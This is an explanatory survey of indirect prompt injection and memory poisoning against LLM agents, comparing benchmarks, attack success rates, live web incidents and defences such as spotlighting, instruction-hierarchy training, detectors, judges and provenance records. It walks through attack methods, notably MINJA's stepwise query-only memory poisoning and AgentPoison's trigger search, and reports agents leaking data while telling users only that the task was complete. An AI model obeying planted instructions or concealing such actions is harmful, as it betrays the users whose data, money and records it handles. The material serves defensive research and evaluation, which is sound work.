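| Safeguard | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks counted as false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (2.3%) | 4 (7.7%) |
| Type checker | 1 (2.3%) | 3 (5.8%) |
| Capability router | 0 (0.0%) | 3 (5.8%) |
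| Judge model | 1 (2.3%) | 6 (11.5%) |

The judge did worst, blocking 6% of the legitimate calls it reviewed and letting through the one attack that succeeded. Nearly all the calls it flagged with the most confidence were harmless.

The other differences are too small to rank the safeguards. The router's advantage comes from a single attack, and Shaw calculates that reliably detecting even a fall from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks per safeguard. On Llama 3.1 8B, the router had no attacks left to stop, and false rejections rose from one to two of 12 legitimate tasks.

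The last column includes some of the agent's own failures, because Shaw counts a false rejection whenever the agent fails to use every tool the task requires. An agent with no safeguard therefore scores 7.7%, even though none of its calls can be rejected. The rule also covers only tool names, so an agent that replied to the wrong Priya would pass.

In the successful attack without a safeguard, the agent sent out the data and told the user only that the requested task was complete. Users who rely on the agent's summary would not have noticed the leak.

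### INFUSE and why the rates differ

A month after the audit, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher rate from a much larger test in *INFUSE*. They studied agents that work on a computer's command line. These agents have no list of separate tools and write one command at a time, which can read a file, install software or contact a server. The researchers combined 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, with 56 attacks, such as stealing login keys or creating administrator accounts. They planted the attack text in files, file names, settings, archives and the output of other programs.

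Across 19 models and 26,220 attacked runs without safeguards, a judge model found the agent compromised in 19.6% of runs on average. Averages for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

These figures don't contradict Shaw's, because the tests differ in almost every respect:

| Test | Agent | Planted text | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4, tools in the prompt | In one prepared result | A call to the attacker's tool | 24% |
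| Debenedetti and colleagues | GPT-4o | In simulated emails, web pages and files | The attacker's goal, by the final state | 46% to 48% |
| Shaw | gpt-5.6-terra, no safeguard | In files, emails and database fields | A call with the attacker's arguments | 2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 19 models on the command line | In files and program output | Text that influenced the agent's actions or decisions | 20% on average |

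The average compromise rate can vary widely depending on which models are tested. In INFUSE, Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in 8.4% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 33.8%. Newer models weren't always safer. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs and often mistook the planted instructions for a necessary step in the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of attacked runs. The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

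Stronger attacks also succeed more often. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used a program to search for effective attacks on AgentDojo tasks. The attacks it found succeeded about 45% of the time against a small open model and about 5% against GPT-5. People with time to experiment can do better still. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition in 2026 that produced over 8,000 successful attacks, with at least one against each of the 13 models included.

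The scoring method affects the results here too, though less than in Shaw's audit. Nguyen and colleagues also ran fixed checks for concrete traces, such as a stolen file or an altered password. These found a compromise in 15.4% of runs, so a lenient judge does not fully explain INFUSE's higher rate. The judge sometimes gave a lower rate than the checks, as with GPT-5.4 (12.6% versus 19.6%). People who reviewed a sample of runs agreed only moderately with the judge, which tended to miss compromises.

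The host program can also change the result. The researchers took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had led to a compromise and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents with more structured tools. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of that drop would probably appear in any repetition, because the researchers had selected only attacks that had already worked. Even so, an attack's success rate in one host program is a poor guide to its rate in another.

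A warning in the prompt helped, but its effect on task completion varied by model. On a selection of especially vulnerable tasks, explicit instructions not to follow planted text cut the judge's average from 58.2% to 14.3%. The share of tasks completed rose by 42.4 points for one Gemini model and fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B.

### When the agent reads the text

An attack can also fail because the agent finishes before it reaches the planted text. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured this in May 2026 with 20 short office tasks. Each had a planned sequence of three tools. Rashidi planted the text in the result of the first tool, then the second, and so on up to a fifth tool that no task required. These are the outcomes for GPT-4o-mini:

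| Position of the text | Agent obeyed | Agent read it but didn't obey | Agent never reached it | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% |
| Second result | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% |
| Third result | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% |
| Fourth result | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| Fifth result | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% |

The success rate falls steeply mostly because the agent often stopped before reaching the text. Among the runs that reached it, the agent obeyed in 12 of 18 cases at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second, and 2 of 7 at the third. The lower rate at the third position might mean that an agent well into its task is harder to distract, but seven runs are too few to tell. Rashidi inferred whether the agent had read the text from the number of calls it made, and this inference can be wrong if the agent used the tools in a different order.

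Since 12 of the 18 successful attacks came through the first result, Rashidi suggests that cleaning only that result would stop two thirds of them. This would be risky, because an attacker who knew this could put the instructions in something the agent opens later, and many real tasks need more than three calls. The office assistant, for example, reads the search results first, but it is just as certain to read an attachment that it has to open to answer the request.

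Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the planted instructions at any position. When the instruction was in the first tool result, the agent made no tool calls in 9 of the 20 runs, so it can't have read the instruction. In the other 11, it called a tool and did not obey. A score of zero can therefore reflect both resistance to the instructions and a reluctance to use tools, which would make the agent less useful.

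The position of injected text within a single result also matters. In AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4o worked best when the text was near the end of what a tool returned, with average success of up to 70%. An email's author can easily put text there but has less control over the order of the agent's calls.

### Planted text on the public web

By 2026, security companies were finding hidden instructions on live websites. In March, Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, reported its first real case of a page designed to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

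In April, Google published the results of searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for instructions planted for AI systems. The archive adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Most of the early matches were false alarms, because research papers and security blogs quote planted instructions as examples. SecurityWeek reports that Google therefore had its Gemini model and human reviewers sort through the matches. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, tricks to improve search rankings and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks.

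The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Particle News' *Researchers confirm 10 live indirect prompt injections targeting AI agents*. A few of these attacks tried to make an agent send out password files and login keys. But Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that "attackers have yet not productionized this research at scale".

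Forcepoint, another security company, reported ten attacks planted on live websites in the same week. One was meant to delete the user's files, one to transfer $5,000 and one to obtain a secret API key. The attackers had hidden the instructions from human visitors, for instance by using tiny or nearly transparent type.

Later reports suggest that criminals' interest has grown since Google's search. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) expects attackers to keep adapting and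 writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

Searches of the public web show only part of the danger. They can count planted texts but not the resulting calls, which happen in users' own accounts. They also can't cover private mailboxes, where the office assistant would encounter the toner advertisement. Google also left out social media, where such text appears too.

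TechRadar's August 2026 report *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes agents that installed the code inside corporate networks after following faulty documentation. Researchers had found unclaimed references on 120 web domains, in the llms.txt files that websites provide for language models. Anyone who claims such a reference can decide what an agent downloads when it follows the documentation. Because the website's owner may have written the page in good faith, a safeguard that checks only for hostile instructions would not detect the problem.

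## Teaching models to ignore planted instructions, and detecting them (from 2024)

A planted instruction works only if the model follows it, so many of the first safeguards were designed to change which instructions models follow. From 2024 on, researchers marked outside text as untrusted, trained models to disregard instructions inside it, and added second models to screen the text or the calls that followed. Some published attack success rates are now close to zero, but their significance depends on how strong the attacker was, how many attempts the test allowed and which other safeguards were active.

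### Marking text as untrusted

Researchers at Microsoft proposed spotlighting in March 2024. The host program alters all outside text in a recognisable way and tells the model not to follow instructions in text altered this way. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) lists three ways to alter the text: wrapping it in delimiters, tagging it or encoding it.

In the office assistant, tagging could mean replacing every space in an email with a caret. The last part of the toner advertisement would then start with `AI^assistants^handling^this^mailbox`. These marks appear throughout the text, while a role label appears only at the start of a message. Encoding converts the text into a code such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it reads. A weak model may misread it. In Microsoft's first tests, attacks succeeded far less often, and performance on ordinary tasks dropped little.

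In October 2026, Han tested plain warning labels on current agents. An outside agent sent each test agent a message designed to make it install a program that would send out private data. With a strong label, which declared such messages untrusted, the share of runs in which the agent failed to refuse fell by 56 to 61 percentage points. A weak label produced a quarter to a half of that reduction. When the attacker added a line that made the message seem to come from the local user, the strong label was less effective but still helped overall.

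A label of this kind is a claim in natural language, so it works only if the model gives it more weight than competing claims. It also does little against false information. If an email contains a false new address for Priya, the assistant can treat the email purely as data and still send the reply to the attacker.

### Training on injected examples

In April 2024, OpenAI described the instruction hierarchy, a way of training a model to rank instructions by their source. The training conversations included instructions from a low-ranking source that conflicted with those from a higher-ranking one, and the model learned to answer as if the low-ranking instructions were absent. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 trained this way resisted attacks much better, even kinds that the training had left out. The gpt-oss format follows the same idea and ranks tool output lowest.

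StruQ, short for "structured queries" and also from 2024, puts the request and the data into separate slots. Reserved markers divide the slots, and the host program removes those markers from outside text such as emails. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples with an instruction planted in the data slot, where the correct answer follows only the request. A similar separation protects databases from SQL injection, but the model still reads both slots as one sequence and has to learn to ignore instructions in the data slot.

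SecAlign, from later that year, trains the model on pairs of answers. Let *x* be an input with a planted instruction, *y*⁺ an answer that serves the user and *y*⁻ one that obeys the attacker. For the printer request, *y*⁺ could be the `create_ticket` call and *y*⁻ the call that deletes customer C-1042. If P₀ is the model before this training and P the model during it, training increases the margin

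*m* = log [P(*y*⁺ | *x*) / P₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − log [P(*y*⁻ | *x*) / P₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)]

StruQ's training only makes the good answer more likely, while SecAlign's also widens the gap in probability between the good answer and the bad one. The StruQ and SecAlign papers both reported large drops in attack success on the tests used at the time.

Training a model to ignore planted instructions can make a harmful API call very improbable, but it can't rule it out the way constrained decoding rules out an invalid token. SecAlign lowers the probability of responses that follow the planted instructions in its training examples, and its developers hope that the change carries over to new texts.

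One response is to train models against many more attacks, and more inventive ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing. OpenAI argues that current methods of finding weaknesses don't scale, and that its latest models already score near the maximum on common robustness tests. An automated attacker can keep searching for flaws as models become more capable, which lets OpenAI fix them before it releases a model widely.

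### When the model ignores too much

A model can also learn to avoid suspicious text. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) argues that the usual measures, attack success and usefulness, both miss this effect. In an example from the project's page, *SecFid*, a model translating a review into Spanish doesn't obey an instruction planted in the review, but it leaves that sentence out of the translation. Both measures look fine because the attack failed and the translation reads well, but the user has received an incomplete text.

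SecFid calls the missing property fidelity, meaning that the model still processes the planted text as data. A test can measure fidelity only if processing the planted text produces a different output from ignoring it. Translation meets this condition because every sentence affects the output. If the task is to list the universities in a document, the planted text has to include something that changes the correct list.

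The office assistant could make the same mistake with an honest email. Suppose a customer writes, "Please delete my account and confirm by Friday", and the user asks for a summary of the day's messages. The assistant should report the request without deleting anything. If it has learned to skip sentences that sound like commands, the user won't learn of the request and the customer won't get an answer.

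### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate program or model that inspects outside text before the agent acts on it. If the detector flags any of that text, the host program can remove it, ask the user, or pass it on with a warning. Anthropic runs detectors, which it calls probes, in many of its products.

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items will raise three false alarms, on average, when an agent reads 300 harmless emails. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the host program stops the task at each alarm, few jobs of that size will finish without interruption. If it silently drops the flagged emails, the agent may miss important messages, such as a report of an outage.

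Planted instructions are also rare in most mailboxes. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and the detector catches them all. Among a million emails, it will correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about one flagged email in a hundred will contain a planted instruction. A user who has to confirm each flagged email will soon learn to click "continue" every time, even when the instruction is real.

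A company's security team would also get far more than its share of the false alarms, because it reads the kind of papers and blogs that caused them in Google's search of the web.

Better detectors can lower the error rate, but they can't eliminate errors if they check only the text. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, point out that the same words can be an attack in one situation and a legitimate task in another. Suppose Priya emails a list of customer records to delete. The assistant should delete them if the user has written "Please do what Priya's email asks", but not if the user has asked only for a summary. A detector given only the email has to classify it the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

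### Asking whether a call serves the request

A judge model, unlike a detector that sees only the text, checks whether each proposed call serves the user's request. A judge that sees the printer request has good reason to block `delete_customer`, but it can allow the same call when the user has asked for the deletion. Siu and colleagues use the term action alignment for whether a call serves the user's request, and they list it with other properties, including whether the instruction came from an authorised source. Checking the source requires knowing which part of the input caused the call, and nobody can yet determine that reliably from a model. They therefore treat their checks as a description of the information a perfect safeguard would need.

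Judges have trouble with calls that fit the request but contain a wrong value. A reply to Priya serves the printer request, so the judge has to detect that the address is wrong, and its input may not include the email that would show this. Judges can also be too strict, as the one in the September 2026 audit was.

Anthropic combines a judge with a detector in auto mode, now the default permission mode in its coding agent, Claude Code. The detector's probes inspect what comes in, and the judge, a classifier, blocks potentially dangerous outgoing calls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that an attack "would have to defeat both independently to succeed". If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their errors were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But a well-disguised attack may fool both for the same reason, in which case the second layer adds much less protection.

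### One attempt and a hundred

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. If an attacker can try it *k* times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, so an attacker who sends a hundred emails will probably succeed at least once against an agent that resists 99% of attempts.

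Published results rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the last two rows from Anthropic's card.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
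| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5, mixed agent tasks | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 6% |
| Fable 5.1, mixed agent tasks | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The gap arises because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If every test of Opus 4.5 had carried the same 4.7% risk per attempt, attacks would have succeeded in nearly all of them within 100 attempts, but over a third resisted every attempt. The average therefore understates the danger to a user whose agent is in one of the more easily attacked situations.

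Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes instead of making every attempt on one person. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker can expect one compromised agent, at almost no cost.

### The published rates for late 2026

The mixed agent tasks in the table come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark grew out of public contests, including the 2026 competition from the previous section. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran that competition with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI safety. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made over 272,000 attacks, so the roughly 8,000 successes are about 3% of the total.

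For the benchmark, Gray Swan chose 1,804 contest attacks that had worked well across models and ran them in 37 scenarios. With Anthropic's injection probes off, the success rate against Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts was 0.0% when the agent used tools, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% when it operated a graphical interface. Among models from other companies, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested those models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards.

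These attacks are fixed, and Anthropic warns that a model may resist known attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. It also reports results only for models that the contestants did not target, since attacks usually work better on the models they were written for. Updating the collection can also change a score. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. In September, after nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks were added to the reported results, the rate was 4.8%.

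Anthropic's other tests use attacks that Gray Swan's software or human testers developed against Claude models. These are the results for Fable 5.1:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Injection safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| | | Probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
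| | | Probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| | | Probes | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | Off | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| | | Probes and call classifier | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But the attacker still got through at least once in 36 scenarios, down from 38 without the probes, because even a rare success is likely to happen at least once in 200 attempts. The probes would therefore look very effective if a company reported only the attempts, and almost useless if it reported only the scenarios.

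The high coding rates arose because Anthropic's system hands a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a separate classifier suspects that it involves hacking. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and every successful attack went through it. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, since the classifier had picked those out for their content. But users get the whole system, and here a safeguard against hacking passed requests to a model that was easier to hijack. VentureBeat had already reported a success rate of 7.03% for single coding attacks on Opus 4.8, or 2.09% with safeguards.

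Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But the model refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models tested, so resistance to planted instructions is a poor guide to how a model treats bad instructions in general.

### A stronger attacker, the same model

The clearest evidence on adaptive attacks comes from tests of Opus 5. In the coding test, Gray Swan's earlier attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts with the probes off. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer, on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. It breached all 40, even with the probes on.

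Which setting is safest also changes from one report to the next, so developers who rely on an earlier report may choose the most exposed one. In February, VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in a coding environment, while a graphical interface was its weak point. In September, Opus 5 was far more vulnerable in coding than in the graphical interface, where only 0.18% of attempts succeeded.

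Anthropic considers the stronger coding attacker a stress test, not a forecast. The attacking software trains on the same scenarios it will attack and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how the agent they are targeting works, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. This is a fair reason to expect lower attack success rates in practice, but it is weaker for widely used products, which attackers can buy and study.

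*The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that several published safeguards that did well against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones. Anthropic cites the paper in explaining its own choice of tests.

### How far to trust a learned habit

The laboratories argue for training by pointing to their progress. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), was more excited by Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection than by any of its other test scores: "Opus 5 is our least prompt injectable model yet." Cheaper models have improved too, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), which covers Claude Haiku 5.5. Training also protects every agent built on the model, including those whose developers never thought about attacks. A fixed text like the one that hijacked GPT-4o in AgentDojo would now be much less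 effective against the best models.

The objection to this training is that learning from examples doesn't guarantee that a model will resist a new attack. The Decoder's July headline followed a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's September test, attacks first developed against an older model succeeded against Opus 5 in seven of 110 browser environments with the safeguards off. Auto mode stopped them all, but that month Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode itself. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

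In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude from a survey of the field that agents become safer when the system's structure enforces its boundaries, and that instructions in the prompt are not enough. This structure can include data-flow rules, which limit where a value from an untrusted source may go.

For the office assistant, the choice should depend on how much harm a single successful attack would do. A resistance rate of 99.9% may be good enough for `create_ticket`, since the support desk can close a bogus ticket in a minute. It is not good enough for `delete_customer` in an assistant that opens mail from anybody, because an attacker can send as many emails as they like and the company can't get a deleted record back.

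## False examples planted in an agent's memory (from 2024)

A planted email normally affects an agent only while the email is in the prompt. If the agent saves something from the email to memory, the effect can outlast the task.

The developer of the office assistant wrote its two worked examples by hand, but many agents collect their own. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) trace this practice to systems that learn from their own attempts at a task. In one of them, Reflexion, a model comments on its past attempts and uses the comments when it tries again. RAP keeps successful attempts in persistent memory and draws on them in similar tasks. ExpeL stores failures as well, with notes on what to learn from them.

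### How an agent copies a false success

Let *M* be the store. Each record (*q*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ) holds a past request and the steps that the agent took, including its calls. When a user makes a new request *u*, the agent goes through a cycle:

1. A search program retrieves the *k* records whose requests are most similar to *u*. These become the worked examples *E* in the prompt.
2. The model reads *E* and *u* and writes new steps *R*.
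3. If the task counts as a success, the host program stores it: *M* ← *M* ∪ {(*u*, *R*)}.

The search program usually compares requests by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

Suppose the office assistant's store contains a false record that pairs "Please take Ms Okafor off our mailing list" with a successful `delete_customer` call. When a user next asks to take somebody off the list, the search finds this record and gives the model an example of permanently deleting a customer. If the model copies the example and nobody complains, the host program stores a second example of the same mistake.

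The record contains no command, so a detector that looks for planted instructions has nothing to find. Torres and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested detectors on emails designed to corrupt an agent's memory. When asked to look for prompt injection, ChatGPT flagged 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, flagged no emails of either kind.

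### An attacker who can write to the store

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker can add a few records to the agent's memory and that a later request will contain a phrase the attacker chose, called the trigger. A program searches for a trigger that gives every request containing it an unusual embedding, close to those of the poisoned records and far from those of the legitimate ones. Requests without the trigger still retrieve legitimate records, so the agent seems to work normally. Its accuracy on these requests fell by only 0.74 percentage points on average.

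The researchers attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that manages patient records. When the trigger was present, all the retrieved records were poisoned in 81.2% of cases. In those cases, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, but only the retrieval figure is that high.

Chen and colleagues also report that 62.6% of all attacks had the intended final effect, such as a collision. This figure probably includes some ordinary mistakes. In one test with the model Llama 3, the patient-record agent chose the attacker's action in only 7.7% of cases, yet 68.9% were counted as having the intended final effect. Without an attack, that agent got only 32.8% of its tasks right.

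With a single poisoned record, the retrieval rate averaged 62%. Getting the trigger into a user's request is harder, because an attacker can rarely choose the user's words.

### An ordinary user as the attacker

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker needs neither a trigger nor write access to that memory.

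The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation, such as that A's data is now under patient B. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning and looks up B, and the host program stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the explanation each time, while the agent retrieves its own earlier answers and follows their pattern. The final records pair an ordinary question about A with a lookup of B, and the memory search retrieves them when a doctor asks about A.

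Across the tests, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led to the attacker's reasoning. The shopping agent stored only tasks that had ended well, but this did not protect it because the attacker, as the user, could approve their own tasks.

Adding legitimate records helped in only one of three tests. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, as legitimate requests increased and the number of attacks stayed the same.

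| Test | 25 legitimate requests | 100 legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Patient identities | 68.9 | 31.1 |
| Medications | 95.6 | 88.9 |
| Online shopping | 98.9 | 97.8 |

Giving each user a separate memory would block this route unless the attacker took over the victim's account.

### MemoryGraft

Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, described an attack in December 2025 that works through a document, such as the README file that introduces a software project. It requires three things of the agent:

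- The agent reads the attacker's document and runs program code that it finds there.
- It keeps its memory between sessions and reuses it for later tasks.
- It treats retrieved records as past successes without checking where they came from.

The first condition is demanding. An attacker whose code the agent runs could often steal or delete data immediately. Poisoning the memory lets the attack continue after the document is gone and can affect other users who share it.

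Srivastava and He tested DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent, with GPT-4o. The code in their document built a store of 100 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned records presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks or sending a dataset to an outside server for cleaning, as proven practice. They were worded like common requests.

The agent searched this store in two ways. BM25, the word-matching formula from tool search, returned the three records that best matched the request's wording. A comparison of embeddings returned the three closest in meaning. The agent then used every record that either search had found:

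Retr(*q*) = Retr_words(*q*) ∪ Retr_meaning(*q*)

A poisoned record therefore had two chances to reach the prompt. If request *i* retrieves *t*ᵢ records, of which *p*ᵢ are poisoned, the poisoned retrieval proportion (PRP) is

PRP = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ / Σᵢ *t*ᵢ

The agent retrieved 48 records for twelve test requests, and 23 of those records were poisoned, a PRP of 47.9%. Poisoned records made up 9.1% of the store, so the agent retrieved them about five times as often as it would have by choosing at random.

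The result comes from only twelve handwritten requests, so it is more a demonstration than an estimate. It also measures only what the model gets to read. Srivastava and He write that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they give no figure for how often.

### From retrieval to action

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) measured each stage separately in current models. The poisoned memories were false facts about the user, not worked examples. One might be that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. A document led the assistant to save the false fact, and the researchers tested in a later session whether the assistant acted on it.

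The table covers memories meant to change an agent's actions. Each model decided what to save. The percentages in the last column are based only on sessions in which the memory was in the assistant's prompt.

| Model | Saved the memory | Retrieved it in a related task | Acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
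| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

From start to finish, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in 0% to 5% of unrelated ones. Claude was safer mainly because it seldom saved the memory. Multiplying its three rates gives an overall success rate of about 4%, but once the memory was in the prompt, Claude acted on it more than half the time. When the researchers repeated 25 successful attacks by hand on Claude's public website, 24 worked again.

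Torres and colleagues suggest that models treat a stored example as less authoritative than a stored fact. They tested five memory systems in a simulated office, with attacks much like the false address for Priya. On average, the agents saved 98% of the planted claims and acted on about 60%. ExpeL, the only one of the five that stores past attempts as examples, acted on the claims least often, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. But one system isn't enough to confirm the explanation, and ExpeL was by far the most vulnerable of the five to ordinary prompt injection, which succeeded 92% of the time.

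### One planted text, many later tasks

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted a single text in one tool result and then gave the agent a series of AgentDojo tasks. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna depended heavily on the memory system, even with attack texts tailored to each one:

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the planted text | Later tasks in which the agent pursued the attacker's goal |
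|---|---|---|
| Letta | 72% | 46% |
| A-MEM | 93% | 44% |
| Memora | 93% | 30% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 9% |

Graphiti can store the whole text, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, and these often leave out the instruction. Without tailoring, the figures in the last column ranged from 8% to 21%. High retrieval therefore doesn't guarantee high attack success, which is another reason to be cautious about MemoryGraft's 47.9%.

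An established memory offers some protection. When Yang and colleagues first filled the store with about 50 earlier conversations and mixed tasks from different fields, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks. But with Memora, 45% of the series still included at least one such task.

### True records that teach the wrong lesson

Some agents condense many records into general rules, and an attacker can corrupt a rule without inventing any records. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways to interfere with this process. The last column gives the range of attack success rates for six models on multiple-choice tasks.

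| What the attacker changes | Are the records true? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The stored rule itself | No | 20% to 91% |
| Some of the records behind the rule | No, some are made up | 19% to 79% |
| The context that shows where the rule applies | Yes | 47% to 71% |
| Which records the agent keeps | Yes | 52% to 84% |
| The order in which the agent processes the records | Yes | 37% to 95% |

These controlled tests count only questions that the model answered correctly both without memory and with a clean memory. The rates therefore measure how easily a bad memory can make the model get such questions wrong, not how often attackers would succeed in practice.

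The office assistant could learn a wrong rule from calls that were correct when they were made. Suppose the support desk closes for a week, and staff rightly use `create_incident` for every fault. If the assistant remembers the calls but not the closure, it may phone an engineer about a jammed printer after the desk reopens. In the test of missing context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the right behaviour on 99.4% of questions where the learned rule applied, but on only 26.7% of those where it didn't.

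### Skills that users share

Users can also share examples in files called skills, which contain reusable instructions and sometimes code. An agent loads a skill when it is relevant to a task. A poisoned skill can bypass the stage at which Claude stopped most attacks, because the user has already chosen to install it.

Pulipaka and colleagues cite 2026 work by Schmotz and colleagues in which prompt injection manipulated how agents carried out skills. MemoryGraft's document also resembled a skill, since it contained recommended procedures and runnable code. The MemoryGraft test suggests that deleting a bad skill may not be enough, because the agent may already have stored records based on it.

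### Recording where a memory came from

Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each record with a secret key after a successful task. At retrieval, the host program would discard any record without a valid signature. They have not tested this. Signing should block records that an attacker's code writes directly into the store, as long as the code can't get the agent to sign them. It would not stop MINJA, where the agent produces the false records itself and would sign them.

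A more useful provenance record would list the outside texts the agent read before it acted. The office assistant could then tell whether an address came from the company directory or from a stranger's email.

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) records which agent wrote each memory and gives that agent a trust score of α/(α + β), where α grows with good behaviour and β with bad. An agent that scores below 0.3 can no longer write to memory. In a simulation, honest agents' scores reached about 0.95 and a poisoning agent's fell to 0.05. Another agent behaved well for 100 operations before it began to plant false memories, and its score then fell from 0.90 to 0.25.

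This is weak evidence, because Bhardwaj tested the developer's own tool on artificial data. The score also rates the agent that writes a memory, not the source of the memory's content, so an honest assistant that saves a stranger's claim would keep its good score. A score that falls gradually is also little help against an attack that needs only one record.

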